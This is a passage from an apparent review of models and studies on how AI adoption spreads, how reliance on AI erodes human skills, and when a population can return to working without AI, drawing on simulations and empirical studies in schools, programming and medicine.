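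Researchers disagree about whether the damage is real outside the laboratory. Baumann and colleagues assume that quality declines and do not measure it, but they think existing studies probably understate the risk. Frigerio and colleagues cite work on both sides. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models collapse when trained on model-generated text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded the same year that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated text to the original human text instead of replacing the human text.

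The second arrangement seems closer to practice, since developers can keep old text and don't have to train on everything they find. Models have also kept improving as AI text has spread. In the test scores that Park and colleagues collected, GPT-4.1 in 2025 did better than GPT-4 in 2023, so any damage from AI text was smaller than the gains from other sources. Models trained on cleaner text might still have been better. Model collapse looks more like a problem developers can manage than something that would reliably slow adoption.

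### Spreading by contact

People may also start using AI just because others around them do, without comparing results. *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of language models as a contagion. In the model, people are non-users, users or persistently dependent users, and they move between these groups through social transmission, recovery and collective reinforcement. Together, these processes can produce tipping points and lock-in.

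Contagion alone doesn't usually produce two stable states. If each user passes the habit to more than one other person before giving it up, the habit spreads from almost any starting point, and otherwise it dies out. The result is different if people need encouragement from several users. As a simple example that is not taken from the paper, suppose that adoption follows

dx/dt = 5x²(1 − x) − x

where x² means that a non-user has to meet two users before trying AI, and the last term is users giving it up. An adoption of 20% dies out, while one of 30% grows until it reaches about 72%. The tipping point is at about 28%.

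Solé and colleagues suggest different remedies from those in the copying model. Their "cognitive immunization" means reducing the transmission of AI use and making it easier to stop. For instance, an employer might leave AI features switched off until someone asks for them. In Frigerio and colleagues' copying model, this would achieve little if AI users visibly earned more.

Comparing the spread of AI to that of a virus can mislead, since people often adopt AI because it is useful. Models based on contact and models based on earnings can both produce slow growth followed by a rapid rise, so we can't tell which is right from an adoption curve alone. A better test would be to check whether people still take up AI when the colleagues who use it are getting poor results. If they do, contact matters as well as earnings.

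### Whether groups can protect slower methods

Copying successful individuals can favour a method that slows everyone's progress. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, compare people who ask AI for suggestions but do the work themselves with people who have AI produce most of it. Both uses reduce the mistakes people make when they learn from an expert and make results more alike, but both effects are larger when AI produces most of the work.

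Variety matters in the model because each generation learns from the most skilled person in the last one. Suppose that 1,000 people copy the same expert. Without AI, a typical result is 5 units below the expert's skill, with a spread of 1 in the model's formula. Asking AI for suggestions reduces the shortfall by 20% and the spread by 5%, and handing the work to AI reduces both by half. Zhong and colleagues use these percentages in one comparison, but the 5 and the 1 are invented for illustration.

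| Use of AI | Average learner, relative to the expert | Best learner, relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Asking for suggestions | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Handing over the work | −2.2 | +1.2 |

In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, people who handed their work to AI did best on average, so others copied them. But the best learner among them improved on the expert by less than the best learners in other groups did, which left the next generation less to build on. After 18 generations, a population that asked AI for suggestions overtook one that handed over the work. When everyone could copy anyone, handing over the work still became the dominant approach.

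The outcome can change if people mostly copy members of their own group. A group that asks for suggestions then has time to outperform the others, which go on to copy its method. Similarly, in the grid simulations, clusters of constructors could spread a practice that carried a disadvantage for its users, while a freely mixing population could not.

Boundaries between groups have to be strong for asking AI for suggestions to spread. In one simulation of three groups, it won when 85% of contacts were within the group, but in a larger set of runs it spread reliably only above about 90%. The values printed for the single simulation may contain an error, because they give both uses of AI the same reduction in mistakes, which would remove the advantage of handing over the work.

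Few professions are that closed. A novelist can see what sells anywhere in the world. A firm could keep its methods to itself, but it would have to survive years of looking less productive than rivals that hand the work to AI. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model has little direct empirical support, and that people using AI might go through generations of learning faster, which could make up for smaller steps in each generation.

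They also recommend using a variety of AI models trained on different data, to keep people's work from converging. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, more varied output would make high AI adoption harder to reverse. So a publisher that wants a wide range of novels has reason to welcome varied AI models, but one that wants authors who can write without AI would do better to pay them to practice.

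## When a population can return to working without AI

At a translation agency where everyone has relied on AI for years, nobody translates well without it any more. One translator stops using it. At first she works badly and earns little, so her colleagues have little reason to copy her, and she may go back to AI before she improves. If she keeps going, she may eventually earn more than they do.

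In November 2026, Lambiotte worked out when such a person can start a wider return to working without AI. As in the model of Frigerio and colleagues, people gain skill by working alone, lose it by using AI, and tend to copy others who earn more. A person with unaided skill s earns s when working alone, so an expert, with s = 1, earns 1. Anyone who uses AI earns b, whatever their skill. The simplest version leaves out crowding and random switching.

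### How one person can start a return

Lambiotte calls the lone non-user a holdout. As an illustration, he lets people reconsider their way of working about once a week, by comparing earnings with someone chosen at random. If the other person works differently, they switch with probability

½ + (β/2) × (the other's earnings − own earnings)

where β again sets how strongly people respond to earnings. A holdout who starts with no skill has, after t weeks, a skill of

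s = 1 − exp(−λt)

where λ is the speed of relearning. At Lambiotte's usual value of 0.2 a week, skill reaches 0.18 after one week and 0.63 after five.

About once a week, the holdout meets an AI user and may give up and use AI. About equally often, an AI user meets the holdout and may copy them, which creates a new holdout who also has almost no skill. Working without AI spreads if each holdout wins over more than one person, on average, before giving up.

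Let T be the average number of weeks people hold out, and s̄ their average skill over that time. The chance of switching rises or falls in a straight line with skill, so the average skill is all we need. Each holdout gives up once, so

T × [½ + (β/2)(b − s̄)] = 1

The number of people who copy each holdout is, on average,

T × [½ + (β/2)(s̄ − b)]

This is greater than 1 exactly when s̄ is greater than b. So the escape condition is that holdouts' average skill, over the whole time they hold out, exceeds what AI-assisted work earns. If most holdouts give up in the second week, it isn't enough that those who continue eventually become experts.

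When people barely respond to earnings, which modellers call weak selection, a holdout gives up with a probability of about one half each week, whatever their skill. The average skill is then

s̄ = λ/(λ + ½) = ρ/(1 + ρ)

where ρ is the timescale ratio, here λ divided by ½. With λ = 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and the average skill is 0.29, so the population returns only if AI-assisted work earns less than 0.29. The average holdout lasts just two weeks. If people reconsidered every four weeks instead, ρ would be 1.6 and the threshold would rise to 0.62.

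With stronger selection (β = 0.8), the threshold at ρ = 0.4 is 0.32. The least skilled holdouts now give up first, which raises the average skill of those who remain. Lambiotte checked this by placing 20 unskilled holdouts among 10,000 unskilled AI users. Their chance of bringing adoption below one half fell to zero as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

The model may make it too easy for holdouts to win over AI users. At b = 0.6 and β = 0.8, an AI user who meets someone earning nothing still copies them 26% of the time. Real colleagues may be less willing to copy someone who is visibly struggling. Lambiotte also tested a rule under which people copy only those who earn more, in a version of the model with crowding and random switching. There were still two stable states, over a slightly narrower range of b (0.20 wide instead of 0.24). A core of skilled non-users also survived, because those who earned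 more than AI users switched to AI only at random.

### Relearning speed and erosion speed

A lone AI user among experts earns b from the first day, without the delay a holdout faces. Everyone else earns 1, so AI spreads if b is above 1. When b is between 0.32 and 1, full adoption and no adoption are both stable.

If people never lost skill, the thresholds for adopting AI and for giving it up would both be 1. Skill loss lowers only the threshold for giving it up. Economists usually trace switching costs like this one to equipment or training that a buyer has to pay for when changing suppliers. Here, starting to use AI has no switching cost, and the switching cost of giving it up grows the longer people have used it.

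How fast skills erode has no effect on the threshold for return. A long-term AI user has almost no skill left whether it took them a month or a year to lose it, so their return to working without AI depends only on how fast they relearn. In simulations, quadrupling the speed of erosion did not change the holdouts' chances. Doubling the speed of relearning raised the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49.

A mixed population tips into full adoption more easily when people lose skill faster relative to how fast they relearn it. At b = 0.6, the tipping point is 59% adoption when people lose skill as fast as they relearn it. It falls to 48% when they lose it twice as fast, and rises to 71% when they lose it half as fast. These figures assume that everyone's skill has had time to adjust to how they work.

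A profession whose skills fade slowly but take years to rebuild would therefore be slow to become dependent on AI, but would also find it hard to return to working without it. A study that measured only how fast people forget their skills would miss the difficulty of returning.

### Why it matters who holds the skill

Two populations with the same AI adoption and average skill can end up in opposite states. In one set of Lambiotte's simulations, b is 0.6, 70% of people use AI and average skill is 0.6. In a profession of 1,000 people, this could mean 600 experts and 400 people with no skill, with 700 using AI and 300 working without it.

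If all 300 non-users and 300 of the AI users are experts, everyone ends up working without AI. If only 60 of the non-users and 540 of the AI users are experts, everyone ends up using AI. The outcome changes at about 200 experts among the non-users.

In this example, skill held by a non-user counts about three times as much towards a return to working without AI as the same skill held by an AI user, because people can see only what others earn. An expert who works without AI earns 1, which gives AI users a reason to stop using it. An expert who uses AI earns 0.6, the same as any other AI user, so nobody notices their skill. That skill contributes to a return only if the expert stops using AI before the skill erodes. If skills eroded twice as fast, a non-user's skill would count about five times as much.

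How much skill varies among non-users also matters, because the least skilled of them take up AI first. Average skill alone correctly predicted the outcome of 86% of these simulations. Lambiotte correctly predicted 97% by tracking the average skill of both groups and the variation among non-users.

### A temporary advantage of AI

A period of low prices can leave a population dependent on AI after prices return to normal. To test this, Lambiotte began with a population that mostly worked alone at b = 0.6, where both states are stable. He raised b to 1.2 for different lengths of time and then restored it to 0.6, running 20 simulations for each duration.

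| Length of the boost, in time units | Simulations that stayed at high adoption |
|---|---|
| 15 | None |
| 16 | 30% |
| 17 | All |

If a time unit is a week, extending a boost of almost four months by two weeks changes the outcome from no lasting effect to certain lock-in. After lock-in, people would still be using AI only because it had once been cheap.

During the boost, the few people who already use AI have to attract others, who then have to lose their skill. The boost had to last 16 time units, or about 21 when skills eroded half as fast and 13 when they eroded twice as fast. When fewer people tried AI at random beforehand, the boost had to last about 24 time units, and the outcome became less predictable.

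"Stayed" here means that most people still used AI after 400 time units, or nearly eight years if a unit is a week. In a finite population, a run of chance events would eventually start a return to working without AI. The week is only an illustrative unit. At Lambiotte's rate, half of an unused skill disappears in about 24 days, half the time in Krakauer's estimate.

A falling benefit can also produce a delay that looks like lock-in. When Lambiotte lowered b from 1.2 to 0.1 over about two years, adoption fell below one half only once b had reached 0.19. When he lowered it over about 70 years, adoption did so at 0.45. In the faster case, most people were still using AI long after it had stopped being a stable choice, because a return takes time to spread.

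### What random experimentation and crowding change

In the simplest version of the model, once everyone uses AI, they all keep using it until someone stops, because there is no non-user to copy. Random experimentation can lead someone to stop, which gives others a non-user to copy. This experimentation can represent curiosity, newcomers or an AI outage.

Lambiotte let people choose a method at random in 2% of their decisions. This raised the threshold for return from 0.32 to 0.48 and lowered the threshold for adoption from 1 to 0.82. The range between the two thresholds therefore narrowed, as it did in the model of Frigerio and colleagues.

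Crowding affects only one of the two thresholds. If AI users lose c when everyone uses AI, the population returns when

b < c + s*

where s* is the threshold without crowding. At ρ = 0.4 and c = 0.3, that is 0.62 instead of 0.32. The threshold for adoption stays at 1, because the first AI user has no rivals.

If c and s* add up to more than 1, a population where everyone uses AI is not stable, and neither is one where no one does, so AI users and non-users coexist. This happens once ρ exceeds about 2.1 when c = 0.3, or about 0.56 when c = 0.6. Work that rewards originality may therefore never become locked into using AI.

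The formula also explains most of the difference between Lambiotte's threshold of 0.32 and the 0.79 that Frigerio and colleagues found. They set ρ near 1 and c at 0.25. Under weak selection, those values give a threshold of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and a little random switching raises it to 0.79.

### Stopping together

The escape condition applies to people who stop using AI one at a time. At b = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4, a person who stops alone fails, but the whole agency could still return to working without AI if everyone stopped at once.

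During a complete stop, nobody can go back to AI, so everyone's skill grows together. Once average skill passes 0.6, someone who picks up AI again earns less than their colleagues, and the habit doesn't spread. At λ = 0.2, this takes

t = ln(2.5)/0.2

or about 4.6 weeks. So in the same model, with the same people, single volunteers fail and a five-week break for everyone works. The weeks would become years for a skill that takes years to rebuild, and the agency would have to accept poor translations in the meantime.

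A population may not return to working without AI even if a large minority still does. If 30% of people are experts who work without AI and the other 70% have lost all their skill, the dividing line in Lambiotte's simulations implies that everyone ends up using AI. For the population to return, roughly a sixth of the AI users would also need to have kept their skill.

Krakauer describes a population that has to switch together for a different reason. Each person either learns a skill, which takes a lot of effort, or relies on a tool, which takes little effort unless it fails. He assumes the tool fails more often when few people use it. With his example values, it never fails if everyone relies on it and fails 60% of the time if nobody does.

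With these values, his equations put the tipping point at about 41% of people having the skill. Below that level, the tool is reliable enough that people keep choosing it over learning the skill. If nobody has the skill, cheaper training could start a return only if the cost of learning fell from 10 to below 0.4. The result depends on a tool becoming more reliable as more people use it. That may be true of a product whose maker fixes faults as customers report them, but when many people rely on one supplier, a single outage can also stop them all.

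### When relearning is hardest at the bottom

In Lambiotte's model, a person with no skill learns fastest. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, assumes the opposite about adaptive capacity, the ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems and try out alternatives. In Battu's model, an hour of practice rebuilds less when little of this capacity remains, because mentors, routines and basic knowledge have also gone.

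With the paper's example values, capacity z changes according to

dz/dt = 4p·z²(1 − z) − (1 − p)z

where p measures how much people explore problems for themselves. It is 0.85 without AI and falls to 0.25 at maximum AI use. Above about 58% of maximum use, high capacity can't last. If AI use then stops completely, capacity recovers only if it is still above a tipping point.

Battu stresses that removing AI may not be enough for a profession to recover. With the example values, a profession that stops using AI recovers by itself unless its capacity has already fallen to a tipping point as low as 0.046. Starting from the high state, capacity would take about five time units of maximum AI use to fall that far, more than seven times as long as it takes to halve when nobody explores.

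A population needs more remaining capacity to recover if it only reduces its AI use. The tipping point is a capacity of 0.29 if AI use falls to half its maximum, compared with 0.046 if it stops completely. A profession with a capacity of 0.2 would therefore recover if it gave up AI, but would continue to decline if it only halved its use.

The trap depends on the square in the first term. If z² were replaced by z, capacity would recover from any level above zero once AI use stopped. Battu states that the exponent must exceed 1 for the low state to be a trap, and presents the numbers as illustrations.

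Individuals may recover more easily. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) cites a finding, dating back to Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885, that people relearn something much faster than they first learned it, and predicts the same for skills lost through AI. The paper describes time as the obstacle, since someone who suddenly has to do a task alone can't pause to retrain. Ebbinghaus's finding doesn't apply to people who never learned the skill.

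Low capacity can also go unnoticed for years. In Battu's model, people with low capacity can still work efficiently within a familiar routine, but they rarely switch to another when circumstances change. The chance of escaping an outdated routine depends mainly on a factor exp(−k/z), where z is capacity and k reflects how hard the change is. Halving capacity squares this factor, so 1 in 10 becomes 1 in 100.

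### Escape conditions compared

The table gives the escape conditions for the example values in each model. A "benefit" of 0.32 and an "availability" of 0.38 measure different things, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by severity.

| Model | What has to change | For how long | What decides whether return is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model of the accountants | A charge on AI use above 0.3 | About nine years | Surroundings have to revert when people stop using AI |
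| Krakauer, one user | Availability of the tool below 0.38 | Until skill recovers | Practice works from zero, unless an opaque tool limits skill |
| Krakauer, population | About 41% of people learn the skill | Until others follow | The tool is more reliable when more people use it |
| Park and colleagues, AI at 0.85 of expert level | No AI until skill passes about 0.94 | About 146 time units from zero | People with no skill can still begin to learn |
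| Caosun and Aral | Less use of AI | Half the loss returns in 2.3 years | Skill rebuilds from any level |
| Battu | No AI, plus training if capacity is below 0.046 | Until capacity passes the tipping point | Rebuilding is slowest when little capacity remains |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Benefit of AI below 0.325, or 0.79 when each person has their own skill | Until the population tips back | Everyone can relearn, and some people switch at random |
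| Lambiotte, one person at a time | Benefit of AI below 0.32 | Until the population tips back | Holdouts relearn enough before they give up |
| Lambiotte, everyone at once | A complete stop, at a benefit of 0.6 | About 4.6 time units | Nearly everyone takes part |

The conclusions differ largely because of different assumptions about relearning. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) keeps Caosun and Aral's rule for how skill changes, under which practice rebuilds skill even from zero. Frigerio and colleagues make a similar assumption but acknowledge that relearning may become harder after long disuse. In Park and colleagues' model, recovery from zero depends on ε, the small constant that lets beginners start learning.

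Raising that constant from 0.01 to 0.25 shortens recovery from 77.8 time units to 28. Park and colleagues interpret the low value as the loss of institutions that can teach, and the high value as what an individual remembers. Their simulations also replace 2% of people in each time step with newcomers, who start at the population's current average skill. A decline therefore passes to people who had no part in it, which makes it an ecological inheritance. When newcomers instead start with a fixed skill of 0.5, perhaps from a good school, the population still becomes dependent, but more slowly.

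If the surroundings stay adapted to AI, they can prevent a return to working without it even if everyone relearns the skills. The models of Lambiotte and of Frigerio and colleagues leave this out, because in them an expert who works alone always earns the same. At the translation agency, clients may by now expect a book in a week. If an expert working alone then earned 0.5 instead of 1, holdouts would earn only 0.14 on average under weak selection at ρ = 0.4. AI-assisted work would have to earn less than that before holdouts could spread. Retraining would have less effect until someone also changed the deadlines.

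Having nobody to copy is the weakest obstacle. A single curious translator removes it, though whether others follow her is a separate matter.

### Which measures could help

Nobody has calibrated any of these models for policy. They can suggest the direction of a measure's effect, but not how large a tax should be or how many days of training people need.

A charge on AI use lowers b. At b = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4, a population at full adoption returns only if the charge exceeds 0.28, much as the accountants gave up AI only above a certain charge. A charge imposed before full adoption can be smaller. Under weak selection, the tipping point in Lambiotte's model is an adoption of (1 + ρ)(1 − b), which is 56% at these values. A profession at 65% adoption, whose skills have had time to adjust, would therefore drift to full adoption without a charge. A charge of 0.1 would lower b to 0.5 and raise the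 tipping point to 70%, so adoption would fall. The charge would have to last until adoption was below 56%.

Battu gives a reason people might use too much AI without such a measure. A firm gains from faster work today but receives only part of the value of a workforce that can handle the unexpected, because other firms hire its former staff and learn from its mistakes. It therefore has too little reason to preserve that capacity. This argument applies only where AI replaces people's own exploration, and it supports charging for AI to prevent the loss of capacity. After a collapse, a charge may do little unless training also raises capacity above the tipping point.

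Retraining has the clearest support as a way to return to working without AI, because relearning speed sets the threshold for return. But it may have to be very effective. At b = 0.6, return under weak selection requires a ρ of 1.5, so people would have to relearn almost four times as fast as in Lambiotte's example.

Helping people work without AI for longer before they reconsider has the same effect, because the outcome depends on how much they relearn in that time. The agency could guarantee a translator's pay for three months while she gets back into practice. This might be cheaper than quadrupling the quality of its courses, and the guarantee would only have to cover people who wanted to try.

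Park and colleagues recommend protecting the means of relearning before anyone needs them. They suggest using apprenticeships, training programmes and documentation to keep ε above about 0.10. That threshold comes from their equations, and nobody knows the value of ε for a real profession. Their advice also fits Battu's model, in which rebuilding is slow because mentors have been lost.

One profession already has official advice to work regularly without AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. Krakauer's model and the simulations by Park and colleagues both support this kind of protected practice, if there is enough of it.

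AI-free intervals could also show people what their colleagues can do alone. In Lambiotte's model, this resembles random experimentation, which helps a dependent population return to working without AI. A few scattered afternoons would still fall well short of the complete stop that restores everyone's skill at once. An agency that wanted the larger effect would do better to give all its translators the same AI-free days than to let each choose their own.

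Rewarding originality strengthens crowding, so it raises the benefit at which people go back to working without AI. For example, a literary publisher could pay more for work that doesn't resemble its other titles. Frigerio and colleagues list rewarding originality separately from measures that preserve practice.

*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* recommends making it easier to stop using AI, and retraining could also serve this purpose. The paper's other remedy, reducing the spread of AI use, seems more useful before most people have adopted AI, because few potential new users remain afterwards.

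The models disagree about how much it helps if tools keep their users engaged, for example by asking for a person's own answer first. Lambiotte expects such tools to slow the loss of skill. A temporary price cut would then have to last longer to lock people in, but once they had lost their skill, returning would be as hard as it is without such tools. In the model of Frigerio and colleagues, practice during AI use keeps skill from falling below a certain level, and if that level is high enough, there is no trap.

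The second effect would help holdouts greatly. If long-term AI users kept 40% of full skill, holdouts would start at 0.4 instead of zero. Under weak selection at ρ = 0.4, their average skill would be 0.57, about twice the 0.29 they reach from zero. An even better result is possible in Battu's model, where a tool that offers rival explanations and leaves the user to judge them can make people explore more than they would without AI.

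A tool maker could find out which effect a product has by testing the same users without AI after three months, six months and a year. If their scores keep falling towards zero, the tool only delays the loss of skill. If the scores level off well above zero, people who later want to stop using the tool will still have some skill to build on.

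## What has been measured during AI use and after it stops

To find out whether it could go back to working without AI, a translation agency would have to test its translators before they had AI, while they used it, and some months after they stopped. It would also need to know what the translators chose to do when AI became more expensive or unavailable, and whether they gave it up at the same price at which they had started using it. In the models with hysteresis, they give it up only at a higher price.

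Most experiments test people only within minutes of taking AI away. These experiments are better evidence about how people learn with AI than about how people lose existing skills.

### Learning less with AI

In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey practised mathematics, some with AI and some without. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared an assistant that resembled ordinary ChatGPT with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary assistant than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. When the students then worked alone, those who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than those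 who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor largely avoided this loss.

The 17% difference is between two groups that were both still learning. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports that it appeared within the same 90-minute session, so the students hardly had time to forget anything. Those who used the assistant let it do the exercises and so learned less from them.

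Shen and Tamkin found a similar gap among 52 developers learning a new programming library. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports that developers who had learned with AI scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others.

Losing AI may also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first experiment, some participants could use an AI assistant that already had the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. The AI group solved 57% of those problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

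Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could reach three by copying answers. In the second experiment, they excluded people using a short test given before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

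In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these subgroups may have differed in other ways, although their scores beforehand were similar. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they lost no money by skipping a problem and had less reason to keep trying than a translator who might lose a client.

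Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested 124 people before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some had AI. Participants followed clues to put six objects in order. Those with AI could give up points to have a simulated assistant reveal where one object belonged. The last column shows how much faster each group worked at the end than at the start, in correctly placed objects per minute.

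| Group | Average number of requests | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 1.95 |
| AI at 0.18 points a request | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| AI at 0.1 points a request | 6.67 | 1.32 |

Every group improved, and the group with the cheapest AI improved least. But the evidence for a difference is weak, because the gap between the first and last rows passes only a lenient statistical test. How long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. People who started out worse improved more, which fits the models where beginners learn fastest, but they also had more room to improve.

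*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that the experiments in mathematics, reading and programming do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. Researchers would have to test the same people again weeks or months later to establish that. Liu and colleagues cite one study, by Barcaui, that found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

### Learning more with AI

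Practising with AI can also improve people's work without it. In *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), 2,238 people took a lesson in professional writing. Some then practised rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, some practised alone and the rest didn't practise. The AI group spent slightly less time practising than the people who practised alone and pressed about a quarter as many keys, but they wrote better letters in a test without AI, by 0.38 standard deviations. Their lead was just as large the next day. By then, the people who had practised alone did no better than those who hadn't practised at all.

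In another of these experiments, people who only looked at a cover letter that the AI had revised improved as much as people who practised with the tool, so the AI seems to have taught by example. This may explain why the results differ from those for fractions, where an answer such as "7/12" doesn't show how to work it out.

Learning gains from AI use can last at least a week. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. In a test immediately afterwards, students who'd had access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them, but only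 9% of AI users did the latter.

Working adults have also kept some of the benefit of AI after they stop using it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm to unaided performance immediately after AI use, and a modest improvement among people with less education. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones.

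In Contractor and Reyes's study, all students had the same time limit, and those with AI studied for about as long as those without. The students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading. Students at home, however, can stop as soon as they finish their homework.

### Thirty months in Chinese schools

Strömberg and colleagues studied AI use at home among 26,811 students in one Chinese county. Using up to 30 months of exam and homework records, they compared students who started using AI with students who never did. After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and an assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores in monthly exams without AI were 20% lower. The loss on entrance exams, which test several years of learning, took about two years to reach its full size of 24% for high school and 18% for college.

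About 81% of the AI users finished their homework so fast, and with such good marks, that AI had probably done it for them. These students accounted for most of the loss. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did almost as well in exams. Together with the experiments, this suggests that how people use the time AI saves matters more than whether they use AI.

However, the students chose when to start using AI. Someone who was losing interest in school may have turned to AI for that reason, and their marks might have fallen anyway. The estimated loss is also very large, at 1.4 standard deviations of the monthly average score, or about half that relative to the spread of scores within a single subject.

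These results give a first hint of how much skill long-term AI users keep. The loss in monthly exam scores grew for about six months and then levelled off. If exam scores measured skill directly, long-term users would keep about 80% of it, which is above the 73% at which the trap disappears in the main example of Frigerio and colleagues' model. But they don't, because a student who has learned nothing this year can still answer some questions. These students also kept attending lessons, whereas a programmer may hand over nearly everything to AI.

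The loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, so students or their teachers may be adapting. But the students had not stopped using AI by the time they took these exams, so the study can't show whether their scores would recover if they did.

### Endoscopists before, during and after AI

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 examinations that they carried out without the software. Slower learning can't explain the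 decline, because the doctors already had their skill before the software arrived.

The study was observational, so differences between the patients in the two periods, or the season, may have contributed to the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), saw several reasons not to conclude that AI alone had caused it.

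A Norwegian trial also measured doctors' performance after taking the software away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
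|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times their odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate, 0.69, falls below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size seems unlikely among the Norwegian doctors, although the two studies counted different growths.

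Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors in their own study had stopped using it altogether. The loss may therefore be temporary. But the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software, since it didn't improve their results even while they were using it.

The less experienced doctors did benefit from AI, so they are the better test of dependence. But they were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between their examinations before AI and those after it, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven found polyps less often after AI than before, though two of those three did only 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase.

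### How fast other skills fade

Older research suggests how quickly people lose skills they don't use. Krakauer estimates that half of the eventual loss occurs within about 106 days for physical skills and 48 days for cognitive ones. The review behind both estimates found that performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. How well airline pilots fly by hand depends far more on how recently they have done it than on their total experience. Drivers who used satellite navigation more over three years lost more spatial memory, and they hadn't started with a worse sense of direction.

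Using AI differs from stopping practice altogether. A programmer who lets AI write her code still reads some of it and corrects mistakes, so her skill probably fades more slowly than the review suggests. None of these studies measured how fast people relearn a skill, which sets the threshold for return in Lambiotte's model.

Park and colleagues used results like these to estimate a forgetting rate for each of four fields. Each estimate relies on one result, and they acknowledge that a model can always fit a single data point. Some of the conversions are doubtful. They spread the Turkish students' 17% over four sessions, although it appeared within one. They say the Polish drop followed the removal of AI, but the doctors still had it.

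Park and colleagues inferred that pilots' average skill had fallen by 38% because 38% of the pilots in one study failed basic tasks in a simulator. But if the pass mark is 70 and every pilot's score drops from 72 to 68, they all fail after losing less than 6% of their skill. Park and colleagues also inferred a loss of about 30% in navigation skill from a correlation, which measures how closely two things change together but not how much either has changed.

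They also write that the four rates differ by a factor of about 25, but one rate is per session, one is per week and two are per month. The monthly rate is about 0.087 for endoscopists and 0.002 for pilots, so those two differ by a factor of more than 40.

### When AI disappears

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians used tools for bypassing internet blocks more.

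Some programmers probably recovered because they found a way to use ChatGPT again. Others may have gone back to working as they had a few months earlier. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people could have lost much skill by using it. A later paper by the same economists, with data on more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

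People often get around bans elsewhere too. Some of the Chinese students reached OpenAI's models through private networks, and some ICML reviewers ignored their ban. If people keep using AI in secret, a ban can't show how well they would manage without it.

Outages are a cleaner test because users don't choose them, but most last only hours. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that people traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down, which suggests that some investors used it to make decisions. But those investors may have still been able to analyze a company report themselves and simply waited for ChatGPT to come back.

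The Norwegian trial is the longest of these withdrawals, but the doctors stopped using AI when the protocol required it, so the trial can't show whether they would have stopped by choice. The developers who turned down METR's study chose for themselves, but nobody tested what they could still do without AI.

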